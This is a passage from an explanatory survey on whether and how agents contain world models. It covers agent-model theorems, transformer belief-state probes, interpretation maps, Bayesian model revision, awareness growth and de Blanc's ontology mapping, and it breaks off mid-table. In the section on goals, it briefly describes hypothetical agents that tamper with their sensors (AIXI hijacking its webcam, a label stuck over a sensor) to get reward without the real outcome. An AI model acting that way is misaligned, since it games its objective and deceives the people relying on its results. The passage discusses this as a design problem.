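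The theorem makes the strong assumption that an agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, which excludes the corridor, where every move changes the agent's position. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could be extended to such cases.

### Reading a probability from an either-or choice

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that do change their environment. They give the agent different goals in the same environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state and never chooses its actions at random.

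A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "reach cell 4, then move left", or a choice between several such lists. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best possible chance.

The observer estimates each transition probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the corridor is slippery, and a move right from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts in cell 4, and the observer gives it this goal:

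- *Either* move left first, then try moving right from cell 2 ten times and succeed at most *k* times,
- *or* move right first, then try moving right from cell 2 ten times and succeed more than *k* times.

After its first move, the agent can only keep returning to cell 2 and trying again, and the rest depends on luck. Its first move therefore shows which outcome it considers more likely.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best first move |
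|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

As the observer raises *k*, a perfect agent changes its first move at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so its first move could change to left at *k* = 6, 7 or 8. The estimate would then be between 0.6 and 0.8.

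If *p* is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

Ten tries take a goal of depth 21, since each try needs two sub-goals and the first move needs one. For p = 0.7, the largest possible error is:

| Failure rate δ | 10 tries (depth 21) | 100 tries (depth 201) | 1,000 tries (depth 2,001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
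| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. But the model can leave out rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, it probably won't occur in a hundred tries, so an agent that thinks the transition is impossible makes the same choices as one that knows its true probability.

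Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, even if its designers never give it one. They add that the proof shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Why a one-step agent escapes

The argument fails for an agent that pursues only goals it can achieve with its next move. Such an agent chooses the action most likely to achieve the goal. If it moves right from cell 2 to reach cell 3, the observer learns only that moving right is at least as likely to work as moving left. The chances might be 0.9 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, or equal.

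Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a perfect one-step agent can't rule out any value for any single transition probability. Its choices would be optimal in any world where every action has the same effects, whatever those effects are. With longer goals, the observer can compare an action's success with its failure, and no longer has to compare that action with a different one.

### Agents that break the assumptions

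No real agent achieves every goal up to a given depth with a bounded failure rate, so Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure on agents that did well only on average. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the slippery corridor, the chance of ten successes in a row is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures in a row and 2.7% for three. A perfect agent prefers the ten successes to three failures but not to two, so the observer can infer that *p* is between about 0.70 and 0.76.

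The test environment had 20 states and five actions, and each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned about it by wandering at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were nevertheless small for the better-trained agents:

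| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own beliefs. In 500 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about five times on average. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from five tries is typically off by about 0.14. In 10,000 steps, the agent gets about 100 tries, and the typical error falls to about 0.03. These errors are close to those in the last column, so the procedure seems to have recovered what each agent believed, including its mistakes.

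The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit world model, but the observer saw only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract an existing model from an agent's choices. It provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### The observer has to supply the states

The procedure recovers the agent's transition rule but assumes its ontology and bridge rule. It starts from a list of states, so the observer must already be able to name cell 2 and give the agent a goal about it. For a robot with a camera, the procedure could recover how often the robot slips, but not how the robot gets from images to cells, or whether it divides the corridor into cells at all.

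*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) seems at first to fill this gap. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. (An agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin at every either-or choice and reveal nothing about its world model.) The proof also uses simpler goals. For ten tries, each goal combines only two lists of sub-goals, whereas the original goals combine all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure.

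He also proves that the theorem holds if the agent can't see the state. Even if every state looks the same to it, an agent that does well enough at these goals must encode the transition probabilities. In the proof, the agent makes its first move and then acts at random forever. It eventually makes all the required tries by chance, so it needs knowledge only to choose its first move. It may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has.

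This works because the goals still refer to hidden states. Suppose a lever turns the corridor's floor red with probability 0.7, but the agent's sensor can't detect colour. The agent would have to know this probability to choose well between goals about red floors, but it could never learn it from its stream. The theorem establishes what a successful agent would have to know, but it doesn't show that any agent could learn it.

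Cifuentes suggests stating the goals in terms of observations instead, and notes that an agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. We add that the chance of achieving a goal about observations depends only on the interface, so two worlds with the same interface have the same optimal policies. An observer who uses such goals can therefore recover at most the interface. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions the observer can still recover this way.

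### Certifying one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that one failure rate applies to all goals. An agent that shops on the web may handle the login page perfectly but misunderstand pages it never needs. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. This would undercut the claim that a very unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, since such an agent could not exist.

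Their proof covers only agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, without memory of earlier steps, so the result may not apply to agents that keep track of their progress. Agents without memory fail at quite simple goals. To start in cell 2 and visit cell 1 and then cell 4, an agent has to move left the first time it is in cell 2 and right the next time, which a deterministic agent without memory can't do.

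Lu and colleagues replace the general guarantee with a certificate for each transition. The observer asks the agent to choose between exactly *r* successes in *n* tries and exactly *r* + 1. In the slippery corridor with ten tries, a perfect agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, and their formula gives an estimate of 7.5/11, or 0.68. For a certified transition, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ)

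For a perfect agent, this shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the earlier bound. But the second term doesn't depend on *n*. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.083 for ten tries and never falls below 0.026. The algorithm also needs a reference value for the probability, and certifies the transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that value. It is therefore better suited to auditing an agent in a familiar world than to learning about an unfamiliar one.

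### Belief states in a transformer

An observer with access to a network's internals can look for the agent's belief state directly. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, passes a list of numbers called the *residual stream* from layer to layer and predicts the next symbol from the final version. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether this list contains a belief state.

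The researchers trained transformers on strings produced by hidden Markov models. Because they knew these models exactly, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each string. One of the models, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so a belief about its current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one. Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales.

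The researchers then recorded the residual stream at every position in every string and looked for a linear projection of it that matched these points. They found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was better in networks with lower prediction error.

The network was trained only to predict the next symbol. But as the corridor's predictive states showed, two histories can give the same forecast for the next step and different forecasts after that, so a network has to distinguish them to predict later symbols well.

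However, the projection can't show which hidden states the network represents. As we saw earlier, blending the states of a hidden Markov model with a matrix *C* can give a different model with the same observable behaviour. If *b* is the belief under the first model, the belief under the second is *C·b*. If a linear projection recovers *b*, multiplying its output by *C* recovers *C·b*, so both models pass the test equally well. The researchers chose the one they had used to generate the data. The networks only observed and took no actions, so the experiment doesn't test what they would represent about the effects of their own actions.

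### Testing outputs for consistency

An observer without access to a network's internals can still check whether its outputs are consistent with any set of states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) bases such a test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

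"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests transformers trained on New York taxi routes to give directions. If two routes with the same destination have reached the same intersection, the transformer should accept the same sequences of turns after both. If they have reached different intersections, it should accept some sequence of turns after one that it rejects after the other.

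The score depends heavily on the length of the continuations tested. The researchers tested a network trained on random walks through the streets by comparing pairs of routes that ended in the same state. The network scored 100% when they checked only the next turn and 50% when they also checked longer continuations. It had learned which turns are legal at each point, but it often did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

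They also tested two networks that play the board game Othello, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. The researchers could replace any move a network chose with another legal one. The network trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the other failed immediately. Championship players reach only a narrow range of positions, so their games may contain too little information about the rest of the board.

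An earlier finding had made Othello a standard example of a learned world model. According to Richens and Everitt, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a network trained to predict legal moves represented the board internally. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. This showed that the network uses the representation, which a projection alone cannot show. But the later tests suggest that whether a network learns a consistent board depends heavily on its training games.

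*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses an *inductive bias probe* to study foundation models, which are large networks that people train once and then adapt to many tasks. A foundation model outputs predictions rather than states, so an observer can't compare its outputs directly with a proposed world model. The probe instead adapts the network to many small artificial datasets and examines how it generalises from each.

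Suppose we give a corridor network a few histories, each labelled by whether the agent's present cell has a charger. If all the histories that end in cell 3 are labelled "charger", a network that represents cells should extend the label to other histories that end there. A network that uses only the last reading would extend it to cell 2 as well, because cells 2 and 3 both give the reading "neither". The observer can repeat this with many different labels to see which histories the network tends to group together. Similarly, if a network trained on the orbits of planets has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should learn functions of masses, positions and velocities more easily than other functions.

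All of these tests check whether the network models a world that the observer already has in mind. A failure is evidence that it does not model that world, but the network may still have organised its experience in some other way.

### Interpretation maps

So far, the observer has decided which numbers or choices count as beliefs. Virgo et al. (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set out the conditions under which anyone may interpret the states of a physical system in this way. They start with a machine whose state changes when it receives an input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns a probability distribution over some hidden variable to each state of the machine. The machine's changes must then agree with Bayes' rule. If *f(y, s)* is the state that follows state *y* after input *s*, the condition is

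ψ(f(y, s)) = the result of updating ψ(y) on *s* by Bayes' rule

We should therefore get the same belief whether we let the machine change and then interpret its new state, or interpret its old state and then apply Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose a machine contains a counter that goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. We can interpret the counter as tracking the odds between the two hypotheses from the earlier coin example, that heads has probability 3/4 or that it has probability 1/4. Each heads triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tails divides them by three. If we read the number *m* on the counter as odds of 3^m to 1 in favour of 3/4, every change in the counter is a correct Bayesian update.

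A machine that remembers only whether the last toss was heads fails this test. After one head, another head leaves it in the same state, but Bayes' rule would triple the odds. Only odds of zero or infinity stay the same when tripled, so the machine can't be uncertain between the two hypotheses. We can still interpret it as having a belief about which side of the coin is facing up now, which can change with each toss.

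The condition rules out some interpretations but rarely leaves only one. We could instead interpret the counter as weighing probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with odds of 2^m to 1. We could also multiply the odds by any positive constant, which amounts to choosing a different prior. We could even interpret every number on the counter as certainty that the coin is fair, since Bayes' rule would never change that certainty. We could interpret any machine in a similar way, much as an unrestricted mapping lets us interpret a rock as running any program.

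An interpretation also does not have to be true. The counter would pass the same test if the coin were fair, or if the inputs came from something other than a coin. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) stresses that the observer, not the system, chooses the map.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals. The machine's states must still correspond to beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, but these beliefs are now about the hidden state of a POMDP. The machine's actions must also be optimal for those beliefs, given the POMDP's rewards.

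This extra condition can separate interpretations that the first one leaves tied. Suppose the machine may bet on heads before each toss, winning 3 for heads and losing 4 for tails. The bet is worthwhile if the chance of heads is above 4/7, or about 0.57:

| Counter | Chance of heads if the coin is 3/4 or 1/4 | Chance of heads if the coin is 2/3 or 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
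| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A machine that starts betting when the counter reaches 1 fits the first interpretation, but we can rule out the second only if we know the stakes. If the machine gained 1 for a win and lost 1 for a loss, any chance of winning above one half would justify a bet, and the second interpretation would fit as well. An observer who is free to assume any goal for the machine can therefore often keep a mistaken account of its beliefs. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent its goals.

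Two later papers extend the approach. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with a principle from control theory about when a controller must contain a model. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's visible behavior, not its internal states. Two machines that always behave alike must therefore have the same interpretations, even if one keeps a counter and the other stores every toss it has seen.

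## Deciding that the model must change

An agent plans with its model, so it needs to notice when the model has failed, whereas an observer who doubts one interpretation of the agent can simply try another. The agent can't treat every surprise as a failure of the model, because some are bad luck. If it sometimes slips when it moves, a walk down a corridor that takes longer than expected may mean that it slipped, or that the corridor is longer than it thought.

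### Bad luck or a fifth cell

In de Blanc's example, moves never fail, and the agent simply discovers that its four-cell corridor has five cells. Suppose instead that every move has a 0.1 chance of leaving the agent where it was, however long the corridor is. The agent starts at the left end, tries to move right four times, and reads "neither", "neither", "neither", "right end".

If there are five cells, all four moves worked, which has a probability of 0.9^4 = 0.656. If there are four cells, the first and last moves worked and exactly one of the two in between slipped. The probability of one slip in two moves is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the whole walk has a probability of 0.9 × 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.146. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the *Bayes factor*, is 4.5, and each walk like this multiplies the odds in favour of five cells by that amount.

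Suppose the agent starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of four cells:

| Walks | Odds, five cells to four | Probability of five cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 4.5 to 10 | 31% |
| 2 | 20 to 10 | 67% |
| 3 | 91 to 10 | 90% |
| 4 | 410 to 10 | 98% |

Two walks are enough to make five cells more likely than four, although the agent still gives four cells a one-in-three chance. Slower walks favour five cells even more. If the agent needs *m* moves to get from its first "neither" to "right end", the Bayes factor for five cells is 4.5(m − 2), so one extra slip doubles it from 4.5 to 9. If *m* is 2, the factor is zero, because the agent could not make that trip in two moves if there were five cells.

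An agent in a real four-cell corridor would still wrongly favour five cells if it slipped between its first "neither" and the right end on both of its first two crossings. The chance of this is 0.19², or 3.6%. The mistake wouldn't last long, since each further crossing has an 81% chance of being quick enough to rule out five cells. In general, the chance that a false model's likelihood ever reaches *K* times that of the true one is at most 1/*K*.

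If the agent doesn't know the slip rate, it has to average each model's likelihood over all possible rates to get the model's *evidence*. If every slip rate is equally likely beforehand, the evidence from the first walk is 1/5 for the five-cell model and 1/10 for the four-cell model, a ratio of only 2. The ratio rises to 7 after two walks and 27.5 after three. The agent now needs three walks to overturn odds of 10 to 1, because a four-cell corridor with a higher slip rate explains the walks fairly well.

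### When every model predicts badly

A Bayes factor compares only models the agent already has. If the agent has no five-cell model and the real moves never slip, it settles on four cells and a slip rate of 1/4, as we saw earlier, and becomes more certain with every crossing. To find the mistake, it has to check whether its best model fits its observations.

One way to do this is a *predictive check*. The agent chooses a feature of its stream, uses the model to simulate many streams of the same length, and counts how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one. Suppose it has crossed the corridor ten times and always needed four moves. The model passes a check on the average length of a crossing, because the agent chose the slip rate to fit that average. Three successful moves at a success rate of 3/4 take four moves on average. But the model fails a check on how much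 the lengths vary, because ten simulated crossings all have the same length in only about one in 5,300 simulations.

The agent has to choose which features of its stream to check, and it may choose badly. It can't just check whether the whole stream was improbable, because any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^−100 even when the model of the coin is correct. If the agent runs a hundred checks on a correct model with a threshold of 1%, it will get one false alarm on average. An agent that expects to go on checking forever can keep the total chance of a false alarm below 2% by using a threshold of 1% for the first check and halving it for each check after that.

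The agent can also compare its model with a simple predictor that doesn't represent cells. For each sequence of readings since the agent was last at the left end, the predictor counts which readings came next. If a sequence has occurred *n* times and the same reading has followed each time, the predictor gives that reading a probability of (n+1)/(n+3). Over 100 crossings from left to right, the predictor's total logarithmic loss is about 49 bits, compared with 224 bits for the best four-cell model. The agent now knows that it has missed a regularity, but not what sort of world would produce it.

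*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) describes Ortoleva's rule for responding to a failure like this. The agent ranks several priors by how much it trusts them and uses the top one. If an event occurs that was too improbable under that prior, the agent drops the prior, updates its ranking in light of the event and uses the new top prior. This helps only if a better prior is already on the list. *Embedded Agency* concludes that an agent too small to store any correct hypothesis will need to learn through updates that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework.

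### Splitting and merging states

An agent without a better model on its list can try to repair the one it has. Suppose its model has one state for each reading, and the agent has crossed the five-cell corridor ten times from left to right without slipping. It has moved right 30 times from a cell where it read "neither", and ten of those moves led to "right end". With a single "neither" state, the model can do no better than predict "right end" with probability 1/3 each time, and encoding the 30 outcomes then takes 27.5 bits.

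The agent can test whether it helps to split this state according to the previous reading. The ten moves that came just after leaving the left end all led to another "neither", so encoding their outcomes now takes no bits. The other 20 led to "right end" half the time, so encoding theirs takes 20 bits. The split saves 7.5 bits in total. It also gives the agent another probability to estimate, which adds about ½ log₂ 30 = 2.5 bits by a standard rule of thumb, so the split is worth making. If the agent looks one reading further back, it can tell the remaining two cells apart and save the other 20 bits.

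Testing one distinction at a time can miss hidden states. Suppose a door opens only if the last two lights the agent saw had the same colour, and the colours are random. Neither light alone changes the odds that the door will open, so the agent sees no benefit in remembering either one.

Splitting whenever it improves prediction can also produce a huge model with many details that don't matter for the task. An agent can instead split a state only if the new states differ in how much reward it can expect from them. Researchers call such differences *utile distinctions*. For an agent whose goal is to reach the right end, the distance to that end is a utile distinction and the colour of the floor isn't. As with value-equivalent models, the smaller model may lack details the agent needs if its goal changes to one about colour.

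The agent can also merge states that its tests can't tell apart. But if one of two similar rooms has a trapdoor that opens on 1% of visits, the agent has a 61% chance of never seeing it open in 50 visits to that room. If it then merges the rooms, it will also mix up its records of them, which makes the mistake harder to discover.

### Models with an unlimited number of states

An agent can use a prior that allows any number of states, instead of testing each split. In a simple version, the agent gives probability α/(n+α) to the next state being new after *n* steps, and divides the rest among the old states in proportion to how often it has visited them. A larger α makes new states more likely. With α = 1, the agent expects about five different states in its first 100 steps and about ten in its first 10,000.

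An *infinite hidden Markov model* applies this idea to each state's list of possible successors. The lists draw on a common pool of states, so cell 3 can be the same state whichever side the agent enters it from. An *infinite POMDP* adds actions and rewards. Any finite stream uses only finitely many of the states, but there are still too many ways to assign states to time steps for the agent to consider them all, so it samples some of the likely ones.

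An agent with such a prior always gives a fifth cell a nonzero probability. But it has to describe everything new as another state, so adding an eleventh lamp to the earlier room of ten would double the number of states it has to learn.

### When the world itself has changed

Sometimes the model was right and the world changed. Suppose the agent has crossed a four-cell corridor a hundred times, with the usual slip rate of 0.1, and then a builder adds a fifth cell. Many of the old crossings took only three moves, which is impossible with five cells. If the agent considers only corridors whose length never changes, those crossings rule out the current length, and the agent has to attribute every slow crossing to slips.

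The agent needs a hypothesis such as "four cells until this walk and five from now on". Each four-move walk multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 4.5. If the agent initially gives a change at this point a probability of one in a thousand, five walks are enough to make the change more likely than not, because 4.5^5 is about 1,845. If the initial probability is one in a million, it needs ten walks. An agent that expects frequent changes notices them sooner, but it is also more likely to mistake a run of slips for an added cell.

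The hypothesis also determines how much of the old data the agent can keep. If only the length changed, the old crossings are still good evidence about the slip rate. If the agent throws away its whole model, it has to learn the slip rate again too.

### Repairing a theory's vocabulary

Some failures require new concepts. Bundy and Chan (2008), in *Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics*, use well-documented cases from the history of physics to study how a program could introduce them. They define an ontology as a logical theory together with the functions it can refer to. Their program, GALILEO, begins a repair when the theoretical and experimental values of a quantity differ.

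One of its repair plans is called "Where's my stuff?", and one of its cases is the energy of a bouncing ball. Suppose a theory recognises only energy of height and energy of motion. A 1 kg ball held one metre above the floor has about 9.8 joules. At the moment it stops on the floor, it has no height and no speed, so it seems to have no energy, although the theory says that energy can't disappear. The plan splits the concept in three and defines

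invisible energy = total energy − visible energy

The theory now predicts the total, while the measurement covers only the visible part, so the two no longer contradict each other. In this case the invisible part is real, as elastic energy stored in the squashed ball.

But the same definition would remove any discrepancy, whether or not something invisible existed. Bundy and Chan also apply the plan to the orbit of Mercury, where it yields Vulcan, an extra planet astronomers once proposed. Nobody found Vulcan, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it. To tell something real, like elastic energy, from something nonexistent, like Vulcan, an agent needs a separate way to detect it, such as measuring how far the ball is squashed.

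GALILEO's other plan, "Inconstancy", takes something the theory treats as constant and makes it depend on another quantity, using curve fitting to find out how. Both plans can be applied to the observation that stars far from the centre of a spiral galaxy orbit faster than they should, given the visible matter. "Where's my stuff?" adds dark matter, while "Inconstancy" produces a version of modified Newtonian dynamics, in which the strength of gravity changes at very low accelerations.

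GALILEO's repairs are often incomplete. For Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, it splits heat into temperature and a remainder, and defines latent heat as heat minus temperature. Bundy and Chan admit that this isn't quite right, partly because the energy also depends on mass, and leave the corrections to future plans. They also developed the plans on the historical cases they report, so GALILEO's ability to reproduce those known repairs is little evidence that it could find an unknown one.

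### The probability of an idea the agent didn't have

An agent that has thought of a new model has to decide how probable that model is. Bayes' rule doesn't help here, because it only moves probability between possibilities the agent already considers. If the agent has kept its stream of observations and actions, it can choose a prior for the new model, such as odds of 1 to 10, and redo the calculation from the beginning. It can't do this if it has kept only its beliefs about the old models.

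The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule for the old possibilities, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. If *P* gives the agent's probabilities before the discovery and *P⁺* those after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities *A* and *B*,

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

Suppose an agent gives a three-cell corridor a probability of 0.25 and a four-cell corridor 0.75. It then thinks of a five-cell corridor and gives it 0.2. Under the rule, the first two probabilities should become 0.2 and 0.6, so that four cells remain three times as likely as three. The rule doesn't explain why the five-cell corridor should get 0.2. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly open and add an assumption that restricts them further.

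Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails when the new idea is relevant to the old comparison. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning your surprise party. This should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

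The rule can also fail when a new idea only divides up old possibilities. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when you realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You expect the cinema's owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you began with even odds, and now think the language is easy with probability 0.8. If you give a thriller a probability of 0.7 when the language is easy and 0.3 when it is difficult, its overall probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

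A defender could reply that you are only correcting careless reasoning, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty. A defender could also say that the change has two steps, in which you first become aware of the idea without changing any ratios and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that you could have learned from. They conclude that a new idea can change how all the old ones relate, so there is no general way to say which beliefs it leaves untouched.

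Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a different problem with a pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. Before this, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" had the same probability. If the ratio of those probabilities can't change, the probability that the other tenant is the singer must be zero.

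It seems reasonable to let the ratio between the probabilities of Bob and "a tenant" change, and keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord. If the other tenant gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each. But suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5 because the coin is fair, and Stonehenge should take its share from the lion. If you treated this like the previous case and gave Stonehenge 0.2, heads and the lion would get 0.4 each, and the probability of tails would wrongly rise to 0.6.

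The two cases have the same form and the same starting probabilities, so no rule that uses only those can get both right. Mahtani explains the difference by arguing that you already had attitudes towards the possibilities you hadn't considered. You would be mildly interested to meet another tenant in a large communal building, but astonished to meet one in a small flat you had visited for years. These dispositions help determine how your beliefs should change. She admits that this comes close to denying that you were unaware of the possibility, and she doesn't try to cover radically new concepts.

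Some artificial agents have such attitudes in a fairly literal sense. If an agent weights programs by length, the program for a five-cell corridor has a definite weight before the agent's search finds it. The agent was unaware of the program only because it hadn't searched that far, and it can work out the weight once it does. An agent with a fixed list of models has no such weight for a model outside the list.

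Such an agent could reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. The usual objection is that nobody has a sound basis for deciding how much to reserve. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects this objection and argues that ordinary Bayesianism is enough. On this view, the agent only gets better at telling apart possibilities that were there all along, so the space of possibilities never grows.

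A catch-all also needs to make predictions, or the agent can't update its probability. Suppose it gives each of the three readings a probability of 1/3. It then gives a four-move crossing a probability of only 0.012, against 0.211 for the best four-cell model, so the agent would become increasingly confident that nothing was missing. The predictor that counts what followed each sequence of readings works better as a catch-all. If it starts with a probability of 1%, it becomes more probable than the best four-cell model after 16 crossings.

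An agent that trusts its old ratios may still not keep them. Schipper considers an agent that is 99% confident in a prior with even odds and 1% confident in one with odds of 2 to 1, and that acts on whichever prior it trusts most. A new idea could refine the even-odds prior in a hundred equally plausible ways, each of which gets 0.99%, while the other prior has only one refinement, which keeps the 1%. The agent now switches to odds of 2 to 1, although it preserved every ratio within each prior. It switches only because it acts on a single prior, and its overall odds would stay the same if it averaged them all.

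Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two tasks. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the new set. In his view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first task before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. On this account, the corridor agent works out how the old cells relate to the new ones before deciding which old probabilities to keep.

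## Finding old objects and goals in a new model

Suppose the corridor agent has seen enough walks to accept that there is a fifth cell. Its programmer wrote its goal as "utility 1 in cell 4, utility 0 elsewhere". If the agent applies this rule unchanged to the new model, it will stop one step short of the end. Before applying the rule, it has to *re-identify* its old states, which means finding what they correspond to in the new model.

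### Goals about readings and goals about the world

A programmer could avoid the problem by writing the goal in terms of readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. But an agent can often change its readings without changing anything else. According to the Arbital article, if AIXI's goal were to see pictures of diamonds, it would build a machine to take over its webcam and show it such pictures.

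A *model-based utility function* scores the hidden states of the agent's learned model instead of its sensor readings. Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of a four-cell corridor. It can walk to the right end in two moves, or in one move it can stick a label over its sensor that makes the sensor read "right end" forever. An agent whose goal is to get that reading will use the label, because it takes fewer moves. An agent with a model-based goal of being at the right end will predict that the label would leave it in cell 2, so it will walk there instead.

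This works only if the model includes labels. If it doesn't, and a label falls on the sensor by accident, the agent will update its belief to being in cell 4 and stay where it is.

A model-based goal also loses its meaning when the agent replaces the model. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds before it finds out that they consist of something unexpected. But the atoms-only AIXI, which never replaced its ontology, ended up caring about the wrong universe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to avoid translating goals between models by defining losses on computations, but an agent with a goal about states still needs a way to translate it.

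### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc translates the goal by matching the two models' states. His map φ (phi) takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If the old model has four states and the new one has five, φ is a matrix with four rows and five columns, and each column adds up to one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

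U_new(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U_old(i)

In practice, he suggests, a programmer could specify a whole family of models, write the goal for one that is easy to understand, and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start and never be without a goal.

He wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, φ should come close to this matching.

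To find such a map, he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which needn't be a true inverse. Together the two maps let the agent use either model to imitate the other. To predict the result of a move in the new model, the agent translates its present state into the old model, makes the move there, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The agent makes the same comparison in the other direction and checks that the two models predict the same readings.

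Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the old and new transition matrices for action *x*, A₀ and A₁ for the two output matrices, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two terms with output matrices follow de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead, which can't be right, because φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so the product φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined.

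### What happens to the corridor

De Blanc searched for the maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. It can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. His program found several of these. The best result from ten runs gave this map from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one:

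| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
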